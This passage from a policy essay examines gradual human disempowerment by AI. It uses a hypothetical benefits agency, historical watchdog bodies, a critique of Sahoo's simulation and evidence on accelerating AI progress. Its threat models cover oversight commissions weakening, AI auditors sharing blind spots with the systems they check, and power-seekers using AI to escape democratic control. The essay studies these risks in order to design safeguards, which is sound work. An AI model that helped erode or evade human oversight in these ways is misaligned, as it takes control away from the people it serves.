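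But if the agency learns nothing in those two years, it will face the same gamble afterwards and will have spent £10 million for no reason. The value of keeping the option open therefore depends on somebody finding out whether the AI works. Australian officials had legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the government kept using it until 2019, so a fallback is worth more if outsiders also test the system and publish what they find.

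Suppose a fallback costs £2 million a year for ten years and averts a loss of £100 million if the agency has to withdraw the AI. Without discounting later years, the fallback costs £20 million in total, so it pays for itself if the chance of withdrawal over the ten years is more than 20 per cent. If it works badly and averts only half the loss, the chance has to be more than 40 per cent, which is another reason to test it.

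### How small handovers hide the chance of withdrawal

The difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of withdrawal, and a slow series of handovers makes it easy to underestimate. Boudreaux told RAND that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations can leave no human really deciding anything, and risk can build up in the same way. Suppose that each of the benefits agency's five handovers adds a little to the chance that it will have to withdraw the AI within ten years, and that one fallback would cover them all:

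| Handover | Chance added | Expected loss added | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: drafts letters | 1% | £1m | £1m |
| Year 3: ranks claims | 4% | £4m | £5m |
| Year 5: recommends decisions | 6% | £6m | £11m |
| Year 7: decides, a person signs | 7% | £7m | £18m |
| Year 9: decides alone | 7% | £7m | £25m |

Managers who assess each handover separately will never pay for a £20 million fallback, because no single handover justifies it. The combined risk of the handovers exceeds £20 million only in year 9. By then the caseworkers have left, and a new fallback would cost far more than £2 million a year. Managers should therefore estimate the risk of the whole sequence in year 1, including handovers that nobody has proposed yet. This requires guesswork, but leaving out later handovers amounts to assuming they will never happen.

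A good record can also make a fallback seem unnecessary when it isn't. If the chance of withdrawal is 25 per cent over ten years and the risk is the same each year, the annual risk is about 2.8 per cent, and there is an 87 per cent chance of no withdrawal in the first five years. If somebody proposed cutting the fallback at that point, most agencies facing this risk would not yet have had a withdrawal, even though the fallback had been worth its cost from the start.

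An economist calculating whether a fallback is worthwhile has to use the chance that the agency will *need* to withdraw its AI, whether or not it would be able to. Without a fallback, the chance of withdrawal can seem to fall. In year 9, an honest official might say that the agency will almost certainly never withdraw the AI, because nobody could pay the claimants. Using that answer would lead the economist to conclude that a fallback was pointless. Boudreaux says he sometimes treats the convenience of following AI's advice as a warning sign, and an agency could treat it as a warning sign when its officials can no longer imagine working without the system.

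## How long-lived watchdogs weaken

The benefits agency's fallback and the commission that checks it must both keep their funding in every budget for as long as the AI is in use. A slow erosion of human control could take thirty years, but two of the best-known bodies that parliaments have set up to protect future generations lasted about five years.

### Failures that are easy and hard to notice

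A legislature can abolish a watchdog, which at least leaves a dated record of the vote. It can also keep the watchdog but cut its budget, staff or legal powers. The organisations the watchdog inspects may capture it, for instance by influencing who sits on it or by later hiring its staff, until it stops reporting things they want kept quiet.

The hardest failure to notice can happen without any hostility. Suppose the commission plants 100 faulty recommendations a year in the benefits agency's queue and always builds them from the same few templates. After some years the officers recognise the templates and reject 95 of the 100, though they catch only a fifth of the AI's real mistakes. The commission then sincerely reports that oversight is excellent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes a worse version called "legitimacy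 laundering", in which people can formally challenge an AI's decisions but almost never succeed. Because the procedure looks fair, it becomes easier to hand over more decisions to the AI.

### Three bodies that closed

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972 so that members would not have to rely on the executive branch's experts. The office produced about 750 studies and papers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records complaints that it was slow, costly and biased. The complaints of bias came especially after a study critical of President Reagan's missile defence plan. In 1995, when a new Republican majority was shrinking the government, the main argument for closing the office was that other agencies did the same work. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of its budget, conceded that it had "done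 a good job" but still wanted to close it.

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment saved Congress $22 million a year and eliminated all 200 jobs there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). The office's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Neither this balance nor the law that created the office, which Congress has never repealed, prevented the closure. Replacing the office took much longer than closing it. The Government Accountability Office produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated science office with 49 analysts. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive the old office, but the final budget left the money out.

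Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law in March 2001 creating a Commission for Future Generations within parliament. The commission could examine bills and, according to the World Future Council (2016), propose its own. Its strongest power was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which let it delay bills. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, calls this an informal veto. The only commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, rarely used it openly because delays antagonised everybody. His term ended in 2006, and Krajnyák dates the commission's abolition to 2007. Members of parliament objected to its cost and its interference in their work. One complained that it was "depriving us of our role" (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017).

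Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, could tell polluters to stop and ask a court to make them repair the damage. On 1 January 2012, under a new constitution, a single office replaced the separate ombudsmen for civil rights, national minorities and future generations. Supporters of the merger argued that separate ombudsmen would interpret the law in conflicting ways. Fülöp became a deputy in the new office. According to the research project Converge, he had a staff of four. He could no longer take polluters to court, and if he wanted an investigation opened or a case taken to the Constitutional Court, he had to ask his superior to do it. Krajnyák notes that the ombudsman had seldom used the powers against polluters before the merger.

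Fülöp had challenged the merger in the Constitutional Court, but the merged office inherited the case and chose not to pursue it, so the court rejected it. He resigned effective 1 September 2012, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office* (2012).

The deputy's post still had some influence. In 2018, the Constitutional Court drew on the deputy's arguments when it struck down a rule allowing unlimited drilling of groundwater wells. The larger problem was the ombudsman's office, to which the post belonged. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, reports that the governing majority had weakened the chief ombudsman's independence, and that an international body found the ombudsman's conduct had compromised compliance with United Nations principles. Meanwhile, the office absorbed Hungary's equality body and an independent body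 that examined complaints against the police, so anyone who captured it gained influence over several watchdogs.

### Have the survivors lasted because they are weak?

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 as a temporary body. It became permanent in 2000 by a vote of 96 to 73. *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, by Koskimaa and Raunio, reports that the constitutional law committee had opposed the change by a single vote. The Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament and four clerks. It handles no bills or budgets. Its main task is to prepare parliament's reply to a report on the future that the government issues once per term.

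According to Koskimaa and Raunio, if the committee takes up divisive subjects such as immigration, its members may split along party lines as they do elsewhere. If it avoids them, it may become "a harmless, hardly noticed organ". *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) compared how members spoke in parliament before, during and after their time on the committee, and found that membership added roughly one sentence about the future in every 300. The effect is real but small, and members can talk more about the future without legislating for it.

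The committee wants more influence. In a debate recorded in the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), it proposed that civil servants finish their analysis of future trends before each election, so the incoming government could plan its response at the start of its term.

Its survival could suggest that only weak bodies last, but the wider record is mixed:

| Body | Years | Strongest power | Outcome |
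|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Publishing studies | Congress ended its funding |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2007 | Delaying bills | Knesset abolished it |
| Hungary's separate ombudsman | 2007–2011 | Taking polluters to court | Parliament merged it into a larger office |
| New Zealand's environment commissioner | since 1986 | Investigating and reporting | Still working |
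| Finland's Committee for the Future | since 1993 | Reporting and holding debates | Still working |
| Wales' Future Generations Commissioner | since 2015 | Monitoring and advising public bodies | Still working |

Israel's commission fits the idea that having power endangers a watchdog. The American office doesn't, because Congress closed it even though it couldn't delay anything. New Zealand's commissioner doesn't fit either, having lasted forty years with real powers to investigate. Six cases can't settle the question, but obstructing the legislators who vote on its existence seems especially risky for a watchdog. Weakness doesn't protect a watchdog if one party thinks it favors the other.

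This is mildly good news for a commission on AI, which mostly needs documents from agencies and vendors and can do without the power to delay bills. The duty to give six months' notice before cutting caseworkers would inconvenience the benefits agency's director, but not members of Parliament.

### A watchdog that loses its own experts

Gradual disempowerment could damage the body that is supposed to detect it, whereas pollution doesn't usually make environmental inspectors worse at chemistry. In its first year, the commission can recruit its outside team from thousands of working caseworkers, but twenty years later it may have nobody to recruit if most agencies have automated.

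The commission will also be tempted to use AI, since no human team can read millions of log entries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI, and that oversight boards may still exist but be unable to control the systems that carry out policy.

Suppose the agency's AI gets 24,000 of 300,000 claims wrong, or 8 per cent, and the commission checks every claim with its own AI. This second AI catches 90 per cent of ordinary mistakes but none that come from a blind spot both systems share. If they share no blind spots, the commission finds 21,600 errors and reports a rate of 7.2 per cent. If half the mistakes come from shared blind spots, it reports 3.6 per cent. If the two suppliers later merge and the shared portion rises to 90 per cent, the commission reports 0.7 per cent, although the agency still gets 8 per cent of claims wrong.

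A different AI supplier would help, though systems trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. It would be safer to keep the outside team's unaided checks and to apply the same tests to the commission as to the agencies. The commission's annual report could state how many of its staff can audit a claim unaided and how often they reject their own AI's findings.

The commission's supporters may weaken as well. A union of caseworkers would be a natural ally in year 1 but would have no members left at the agency by year 9. If the state comes to depend less on its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, closing a watchdog would also become politically easier at about the time it had the most to report.

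### Shifting the burden onto the protector

Using one institution to protect people from another can make the protector a new weakness. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If governments regulate AI-made media to protect culture, they gain power over how citizens understand the world, and citizens may find it harder to hold them to account. If citizens instead get more direct power over the government, anything that distorts public opinion will affect the government more.

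A monitoring commission has the same problem on a smaller scale. Once it exists, legislators may stop asking their own questions about automation because they see that as the commission's job. If a vendor or minister then captures the commission, its approval could make people less suspicious than they would have been with no commission.

Protection can still help if it shifts a burden to a body under less pressure than the one that carried it before. The agency's director saves 580 salaries by automating, while a commission with a separate budget gains nothing from those cuts. But the commission does gain from replacing its own analysts, so the difference in pressure may shrink with time. The argument that protection backfires is therefore a good reason to inspect the commission, but a weaker reason not to have one.

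### Sahoo's simulation

Sahoo doubts that the usual remedies can do more than delay the loss. In the paper's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years with no precautions, and in 25 to 35 years with procedures for challenging AI decisions and minimum levels of attention for high-impact problems.

The main equation tracks *C*, the capacity of people in an institution to contest and change what AI recommends. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

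*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − δ*D* − α*U*)

*D* is the share of decisions about resources that people no longer deliberate over, from 0 to 1. *U* is 1 in a year when the human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates all these decisions and leaves its human capacity unused loses 17 per cent of that capacity a year.

In a second equation, *D* = *f*(*S*, 1/*C*), delegation depends on the remaining capacity and on *S*, which measures how strongly AI systems amplify attention-grabbing events. Delegation increases as outrage grows or capacity shrinks, so losses of capacity reinforce themselves. Sahoo argues that once capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs so much compared with using AI that no institution will do it.

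The first equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. It stays level only if the institution delegates nothing and keeps its people in practice. The decline in capacity under delegation is therefore an assumption built into the simulation, not a result of it, and the chosen rates largely determine how fast the decline happens.

A simple calculation shows how much the rates matter. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent of the original capacity, a figure chosen here for illustration, and the institution suffers the largest possible loss every year:

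| Sahoo's scenario | δ | α | Largest yearly loss | Years until 10% remains | Sahoo's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5% | 45 | 40–50 years |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 17% | 12 | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30% | 6 | 8–12 years |

This one-line calculation roughly reproduces the pattern of Sahoo's results. Sahoo takes the irreversible loss in all three scenarios as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but each scenario's equation allows only decline, so all three were bound to show it.

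Suppose the institution trains enough people each year to restore 5 per cent of its original capacity. Even if it delegates everything and people don't practise, capacity settles at about 29 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.17) and never reaches the threshold. If people do practise, α drops out and capacity settles at about 63 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.08). A small, steady programme of training and practice therefore changes the outcome. Sahoo would probably reply that institutions won't keep paying for one. That may be right, but the equation doesn't test this political claim.

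The delay from the usual remedies has a similar weakness. Neither equation represents a procedure for challenging decisions, so its effect must depend on how Sahoo chose to add it. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 25 to 35 years with the usual remedies, while a chart gives 25 years, plus or minus four. The chart also shows capacity recovering under Sahoo's full set of reforms, which the main equation as written can't produce.

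The rates come from a wide range of studies. Sahoo cites research in which people lose 10 to 20 per cent of a complex mental skill in a month, and uses 9 per cent a year for institutions. To check the model against history, the paper reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right as described, since $150 billion was about 5 per cent of what the government spent in 2007. A fall in spending after a financial crisis is also weak evidence about delegation to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are very uncertain and that one country's budget is thin evidence.

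The simulation is best read as a precise statement of a worry. Its description of how crises pull staff away from long-term work is more persuasive than its dates. An analyst hired to study slow risks spends one year on an emergency, then another, and eventually leaves, even though nobody cut the budget for slow risks.

### Protecting a watchdog from its government

Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term institutions, which only a supermajority of legislators could change, and a rule that people must deliberate over certain major decisions. Sahoo also proposes "firewalls" between the economy, politics and culture, including capital controls and limits on companies' political speech. Protected budgets are more practical than the firewalls, which would be far more disruptive than anything a monitoring commission needs and raise serious questions about free speech.

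A protected budget would have helped the American office, which Congress closed by cutting off its funding. But a supermajority rule fails when one party or alliance has a supermajority. Hungary's governing alliance won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and wrote the constitution that merged the ombudsmen. Such rules also make good institutions harder to create. Finland's committee received 57 per cent of the votes in 2000, so a two-thirds requirement would have kept it temporary.

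Staggered terms protect against sudden capture. If a commission has nine members serving nine-year terms, and one leaves every year, a government appoints only four of them in four years, but eight in eight years. Israel's commission had one commissioner, so the end of a single term gave the Knesset a convenient moment to close it. Staggered terms would have removed that moment, but Knesset members would still have been irritated with the commission.

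Courts can enforce a duty only if someone independent brings the case. Fülöp's challenge ended because the right to continue it passed to the office that had replaced his. In Britain, by contrast, campaign groups brought the cases over the government's climate plans. A law on AI monitoring should let citizens and opposition members sue if a minister withholds the commission's budget or leaves its seats empty. Winning in court may still not be enough. The Israel Democracy Institute's *A Review of the Main Steps to Weaken Democracy in Israel* reports that Israel's High Court struck down the government's dismissal of the attorney general, but that the government was refusing to cooperate with the attorney general's office.

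Several overlapping bodies could cover for one another. Suppose three watchdogs each have a 30 per cent chance of failing over twenty years for reasons of their own. If those reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of an event that disables all of them, such as a hostile parliamentary majority or a flaw in the AI they all use, the chance of losing all three rises to about 12.4 per cent, and a fourth watchdog would lower it only to 10.7 per cent. Separate funding, different people making the appointments and different AI suppliers would therefore do more good than a fourth body. Overlap also exposes watchdogs to political attack. Duplication was the main charge against the American office, though Congress could later rebuild some of the lost work at the Government Accountability Office because that agency still existed.

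All these protections make a watchdog harder for voters to change. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes devices that move authority to independent bodies from devices that bind politicians to rules they can break only at a cost. Both limit what the next parliament can do. Tremmel's *Four Branches Model of Government* (2021) raises two concerns about long-lasting constitutions: later generations may be worse off under old rules, and they lose some of their right to govern themselves. The second is a particular problem here, because people who can't close or correct a commission that has become useless have lost some of the control over their government that the commission was supposed to protect.

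A reasonable compromise is to protect the commission's existence, data and minimum budget, but leave every decision about AI to ministers and Parliament. If the commission wrongly said that 150 caseworkers were needed, a minister could refuse. Abolishing the commission could require two ordinary majorities with a general election between them, which is how Sweden amends its constitution. Voters would keep the final say, but a new government couldn't close the commission in its first budget. This rule wouldn't save a body that voters or their representatives persistently dislike. The Republicans who closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 kept control of Congress in the 1996 election, and could have voted to close it a second time.

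## When standing institutions are worth their cost

Protecting a commission from the next government makes sense only if the commission is worth having. The case for standing institutions has five premises:

1. People can lose control to AI without any decisive event.
2. Capability-triggered safeguards would miss such a loss.
3. Standing institutions could notice it.
4. Somebody with authority would act on what they found.
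5. The harm they prevent is worth more than they cost.

The case fails if any of these premises is false, so one weak premise can undermine it. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the first four, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). That doesn't defeat the case, because people insure against much less likely things.

### Is a decisive event necessary?

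The idea that people could lose control to AI without a decisive event now has support inside the AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking personally, argues that sensible handovers to AI could leave people comfortable but no longer in control, even if engineers made AI safe. The lecturer grants that no single group controls the world today, but argues that people collectively are still the main force in it and could lose that position.

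In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post written in about an hour and a half, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more doubtful that the falling value of human labour would disempower everyone or kill huge numbers of people. But Greenblatt thinks a small group could well end up with most of the power. Greenblatt considers AI with the wrong goals a more likely way for everyone to lose control, and therefore works on that instead.

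A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, which makes an economic version of the argument, replied in the comments that nearly everyone could plausibly be disempowered. For about 200 years, the powerful have had good reasons to want ordinary people to do well. The co-author argued that this incentive is worth preserving even if nobody can trace each step from its loss to a catastrophe.

This disagreement matters less than it seems for a benefits agency. If a minister's small circle controlled the AI that decides every claim, claimants would lose their influence even though a few people would gain some. A commission that counts the people who can still decide claims would therefore be useful under Greenblatt's forecast too.

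### Would capability triggers miss it?

The benefits agency went from 600 caseworkers to none without its AI crossing any developer's threshold. A developer could add a threshold for dependence to its current list, but it can't see the agency's payroll and has little reason to ask about it, because dependent customers are good for sales.

A government could set such a trigger itself. The agency's duty to give notice before it drops below 450 caseworkers is one example, but it works only if somebody keeps counting caseworkers. A trigger for slow erosion therefore needs a standing institution to keep the count.

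| | Capability-triggered safeguard | Standing institution |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A test or forecast showing that a model can do a listed dangerous thing | A date in the calendar, or nothing, because the work is continuous |
| Who acts | The company that built the model | The body reports, then a minister or legislature decides |
| How fast | Within days, if the company is willing | Months or years |
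| What it misses | Heavy reliance on models that pass every test | Dangers that develop inside a company between reports |
| How it fails | The company notices too late, moves the threshold or drops its promise | Ministers ignore it, cut its budget or capture it, or its own experts disappear |

### Is AI moving too fast for slow institutions?

A new commission needs a year or two to hire staff and collect its first figures. If AI changes society drastically in that time, those figures will already be out of date.

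The most striking evidence of speed comes from the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November 2026 for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

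Pachocki reports in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, and he expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. If the new rate lasted and a body reviewed AI every two years, about four such drops would happen between reviews.

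The recent fall may be partly a one-off, because it may reflect a backlog of research that can clear only once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI also attributes most of the speed-up to long-term research and spending on computing, and a smaller part to automation.

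The measure is also narrow. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training. The sevenfold figure therefore exaggerates how much AI as a whole has sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be a measurement error, though thezvi doubts it.

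Broader measures also show acceleration, but less of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. METR's study of Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check many of METR's findings.

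Researchers disagree more about the cause. If AI is speeding up its own development, the process could feed on itself. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration could be due to its use of AI in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

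software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If both inputs double, the pace doubles too, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Fifty-five per cent of the original 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic's speed-up repeats one OpenAI had already had. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If the two had compounded, the industry would be moving at four times its original pace, which it isn't. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

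There is also evidence that AI is less capable at real work than benchmarks imply. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Measured by how long a person would take, the tasks were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long. These figures are compatible with fast progress, because a tool that fails one time in five can still do a lot of work if its output is easy to check. But they suggest that people will work alongside AI for longer than the most dramatic forecasts imply.

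The pace of AI progress has probably about doubled at one leading company, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether it will double again. That is too fast for a commission that takes five years to get established. But replacing the staff of a benefits office takes more than better models, because managers still have to sign contracts, change procedures and sometimes wait for a new law.

A law could also tie reviews to how many decisions the agency hands over to AI. It could require a review every two years, and also whenever the share of claims that people decide falls below 90, 80 or 70 per cent of the fixed baseline. If the agency did eight years' worth of automation in eighteen months, it would still face three reviews.

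### Could well-aligned AI do the job instead?

*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond Douglas, 2025) lists six common objections to the paper Douglas wrote with Kulveit and others. One is that if AI reliably did what people wanted, it might warn them that they were losing control and help them regain it. Another is that people could keep their share of the economy by investing in AI companies, as they already do through index funds. A third is that the economy might grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Douglas wants somebody to work out the strongest version of each.

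Greenblatt has the most developed version of the argument about aligned AI. Greenblatt thinks the problem would mostly go away if every person had a capable AI adviser loyal to them. The adviser would invest its owner's money and point out when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters of a democracy.

Greenblatt would make such advisers possible by forcing AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models. Those firms could compete to offer the version that serves users most faithfully, with separate controls to stop people making biological weapons. Greenblatt's other favourite remedy is to raise public awareness through transparency and frequent model releases, although AI may advance too quickly for this to help much.

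At the benefits agency, a loyal adviser could tell a claimant that a refusal was wrong and write the appeal. It could also tell voters that the number of caseworkers had fallen from 600 to 20, but only if someone had published the figures. Greenblatt's plan needs inspectors too, to check that companies give outside firms the access they need. So loyal advisers would make a commission more useful, but they would depend on a similar body themselves.

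Commenters on Greenblatt's post raise two harder problems. First, a citizen's AI adviser might be far weaker than the government's. An adviser like GPT-4 would be arguing with a state that runs tens of thousands of better models, and might be persuaded by them. Second, a worker whom robots have made redundant has little to bargain with, however good the advice.

The second problem seems more serious. Good advice helps people notice they are losing influence, but it doesn't give them more. Even a perfectly aligned AI at the agency might not object to the job cuts, since it works for a director who wants cheaper claims.

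### Would anyone in power act?

A commission that notices every problem still needs somebody to act on its reports. One of Greenblatt's commenters argues that a system giving everyone a loyal adviser would be "the thing everyone in power is trying to dismantle". People in power could also try to dismantle a commission or a reserve, particularly after crunch time, when whoever controls the best AI may be able to rewrite any law.

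Another commenter replies that powerful political parties, companies and agencies want different things, and that some would defend the system because their rivals wanted to weaken it.

None of the laws described here would restrain a group that commanded both the best AI and the armed forces. But if power was still divided, closing an existing body would take a public vote, and opponents could rally against the closure. Human staff also make abuses of power harder while the state still needs them. A leader who wants to cut off an opposition town's benefits has to persuade 600 caseworkers in year 1, but only has to change the software in year 9.

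Competition between countries is a more ordinary reason for inaction. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, partly because countries that give up AI's benefits may fall behind. The strongest economies could then be the ones whose citizens have the least say. Douglas calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term".

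As a stopgap, standing institutions are worth having if people use the extra time to find better ways of governing. Douglas hopes that AI will make these possible, for instance by mediating disputes better than humans can or by letting people prove a fact without revealing private information. If no better ways of governing arrive, standing institutions will only have postponed the loss of control.

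The more a country's rules slow its growth, the further it falls behind. If its rivals grow by 3 per cent a year and its precautions cost it a tenth of a percentage point of growth, its economy will be about 2 per cent smaller than theirs after 20 years. If the precautions cost a full point, it will be about 18 per cent smaller. Keeping 150 caseworkers in practice and counting who decides what would surely cost closer to a tenth of a point. Banning AI from most offices would cost closer to a full point, and voters would overturn the ban within a few elections.

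Armed forces are an exception, since a small disadvantage could lose a war, so limits there probably need an agreement between rivals. Douglas also warns against treating competition as the whole problem, because people and organisations seek influence even without rivals.

### What the institutions would have to prevent

Suppose the benefits agency pays £7.5 million a year for its reserve, £2 million for its fallback and £0.5 million towards the commission. That is £100 million over ten years. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a costly loss of control in that time, a 95 per cent chance that capability triggers would miss it, and a 70 per cent chance that the commission would notice it while people could still put it right. These figures are invented. The spending pays for itself if:

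0.20 × 0.95 × 0.70 × chance that somebody acts × size of the loss > £100 million

| Chance that somebody acts | Basis | Loss that would justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | British ministers' acceptance of climate recommendations | £3.3 billion |
| 40% | Invented middle case | £1.9 billion |
| 80% | Texas legislators' adoption of sunset recommendations | £0.9 billion |

Losses on this scale do happen. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, but most agencies could never lose that much. The full set of institutions therefore looks justified for the largest systems but hard to justify for a small licensing office, which could share a reserve with neighbouring offices.

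Getting ministers to act on the commission's reports more often would help more than improving its measurements. If the commission noticed every problem instead of 70 per cent of them, the expected benefit would rise by about 43 per cent. If ministers acted at the rate of Texas legislators rather than that of British ministers, the benefit would more than triple. Requiring a vote on its reports might therefore be more useful than paying for a larger research staff.

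A cheaper package would contain only the baseline, the planted errors and the outside team. To be worth its cost of £0.5 million a year, it would have to guard against a loss of about £94 million in the middle case. But without a reserve, the commission might find a problem that nobody could fix, so the chance of effective action would be below 40 per cent.

Nobody yet has evidence that a particular institution lowers the risk of permanently losing human control to AI. People who fear that loss will find these sums far too small, because even a slight reduction in the risk would be worth more than any payroll. But that reasoning could justify almost any expense, and it can't support a particular institution without such evidence.

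### Three futures

In the first future, the dangerous year comes soon, perhaps in 2027, when Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin. Capability-triggered safeguards would then provide most of the protection, because companies can secure a model much faster than a parliament can pass a law. A commission founded that year might publish its first report after the danger had passed. But people who can run payments, hospitals and power grids by hand would be very valuable if governments had to switch off AI systems they no longer trusted.

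In the second future, AI spreads through offices over decades and no single year stands out. Company safeguards would still be useful against weapons and cyberattacks, but they would have little effect on who runs the country. Standing institutions suit this future best because they would have time to correct their mistakes, and ministers could compare agencies that kept a reserve with agencies that didn't.

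In the third, people get through a dangerous year and gradual adoption follows. This could be the hardest of the three for a watchdog. AI would have helped solve the crisis, so people would trust it more, and the safety problems that had made them cautious would seem to be over. Companies might relax their emergency safeguards just as every ministry started handing its work to AI.

Nobody can give reliable odds for these futures, so the best measures to fund are those that help in all three. Recording who makes which decisions today is the cheapest, and nobody can do it properly later. Keeping some people able to run essential services without AI helps in both a sudden shutdown and a slow decline. So do readable records and contracts that let an agency leave its vendor.

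Outside access to AI companies' data would also be useful both in a dangerous year, when inspectors could check whether a company had crossed its threshold, and in a slow decline, when they could track how many of its own decisions the company had passed to AI. Such access currently depends on the company's consent. Anthropic agreed to give METR access and decided what METR could publish.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

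Some measures that help in a dangerous year would make a slow loss of control more likely. Douglas gives the example of a government that merges AI development into one nationalised laboratory. This would probably reduce racing between companies, and therefore the risk of AI with the wrong goals. But it might also make a coup easier, leave the rest of society less prepared, and weaken citizens' position against the state.

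Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern when the danger is rapid AI development. But a commission on human influence relies on what others publish, and it could do very little if companies and ministries withheld information like this for twenty years.

Cotra's plan for crunch time would have AI find and repair security holes in power grids, which means giving it deep access to them. After the crisis, engineers might have no practical way to maintain the repaired systems without AI. Later reviews would therefore need a baseline from before the emergency.

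Governments often keep powers they took in a crisis. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and extended it six times. It ended two years later, but by then parliament had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. An expiry date that applied only to the state of emergency would not have prevented this.

A law on AI emergencies could prevent emergency powers from becoming permanent without proper review. Each power would end after twelve months unless parliament extended it. Before extending a power or copying it into permanent law, parliament would have to review the proposal against conditions before the emergency. The government would also have to name the people who would take over each function from AI when the power ended, and make sure they kept practising that work throughout the emergency.
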